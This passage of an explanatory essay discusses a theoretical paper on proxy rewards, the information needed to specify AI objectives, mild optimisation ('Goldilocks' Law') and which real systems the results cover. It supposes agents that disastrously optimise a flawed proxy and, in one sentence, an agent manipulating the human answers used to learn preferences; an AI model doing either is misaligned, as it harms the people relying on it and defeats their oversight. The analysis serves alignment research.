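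The third condition is also unrealistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem therefore uses groups of outcomes whose members all have the same true reward, and replaces p with the best chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay enormous, but their argument assumes that the members of a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group instead contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one was attainable would be about 63 per cent, and the bound in the example would fall from four million bits to about six. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes, but nobody has measured where.

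### Limiting capability

The agent in the theorem is dangerous because it optimises a poor proxy without restraint. A third result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises only a little. It starts with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information. It then shifts towards policies with more proxy reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A number λ sets how strongly the agent optimises.

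If the agent starts with two equally likely policies and one scores a point higher on the proxy, setting λ to 0.1 raises that policy's probability from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. With a large λ, the agent chooses that policy almost every time.

The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Then, for any positive limit on the information, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give average performance above V₀. The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. Optimizing slightly for this proxy improves performance on average, because the noise is as likely to help as to hurt.

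So an agent with the right amount of capability can avoid catastrophe and do something useful with an objective that would be disastrous for a stronger agent. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a safe λ or how large the benefit is, and it could be tiny when the proxy contains little information. Developers already use rough versions of this restraint when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

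### Which systems might escape

Marklund and colleagues claim too much when they write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. Real systems can break the theorem's assumptions in several ways.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the example of the 1,000 lists, a designer who could wait until the agent knew which list it faced would only have to answer questions about that list, which would take about a thousandth of the information. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of human preferences as a possible remedy. This would work less well if the agent could manipulate the answers, or if people couldn't understand the options.

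Human feedback also tends to carry information about the environment. People usually compare outputs that a model has produced, so they focus on achievable outcomes. The proxy then depends on the environment as well as the true reward, which violates the first condition. The second condition is also doubtful, since people may have come to value health and friendship partly because their world makes both possible.

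The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as training a model to imitate what people write or having a supervisor approve each step before an agent takes it. The drawback is that an agent limited to actions people already understand may never find a cure that people couldn't find themselves.

Many current systems learn from rewards for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters. Once in use, they don't explicitly maximise anything, though they might behave as if they did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. Their theorem applies best to a highly capable agent that keeps optimising a fixed measure of results for a long time without human correction.

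Finally, the model assumes that a single true reward exists. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. If people disagree, or haven't formed a view about unfamiliar outcomes, a designer may have no complete r\* to transmit.

### Risk without simple goals

The argument that capable AI could be dangerous doesn't require the AI's goals to be simple. Yudkowsky worries about squiggles because, whatever their size or complexity, they would be worthless even to someone with a very broad view of what is valuable. Likewise, the complexity of the random reward network gives people no protection.

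Training can miss a complicated target even without a bias towards simple goals. If exactly one 1,000-bit objective were acceptable and training picked a 1,000-bit objective uniformly at random, the chance of success would be one in 2^1000. Training doesn't pick at random, so this calculation doesn't show that failure is likely. The likelihood of failure depends on how much relevant information training gives the agent, and on whether the agent comes to pursue what that information describes.

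A simple goal doesn't have to be dangerous. "Do what these people would want if they understood the consequences" is a short instruction that could be enough for an agent with a good enough model of people. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the writing and feedback from which the agent learned that model count as part of the designer's message, so an instruction of a few dozen bits could depend on terabytes of information about human values. The instruction would still fail if the model were wrong about what those people would want in the situations the agent creates.
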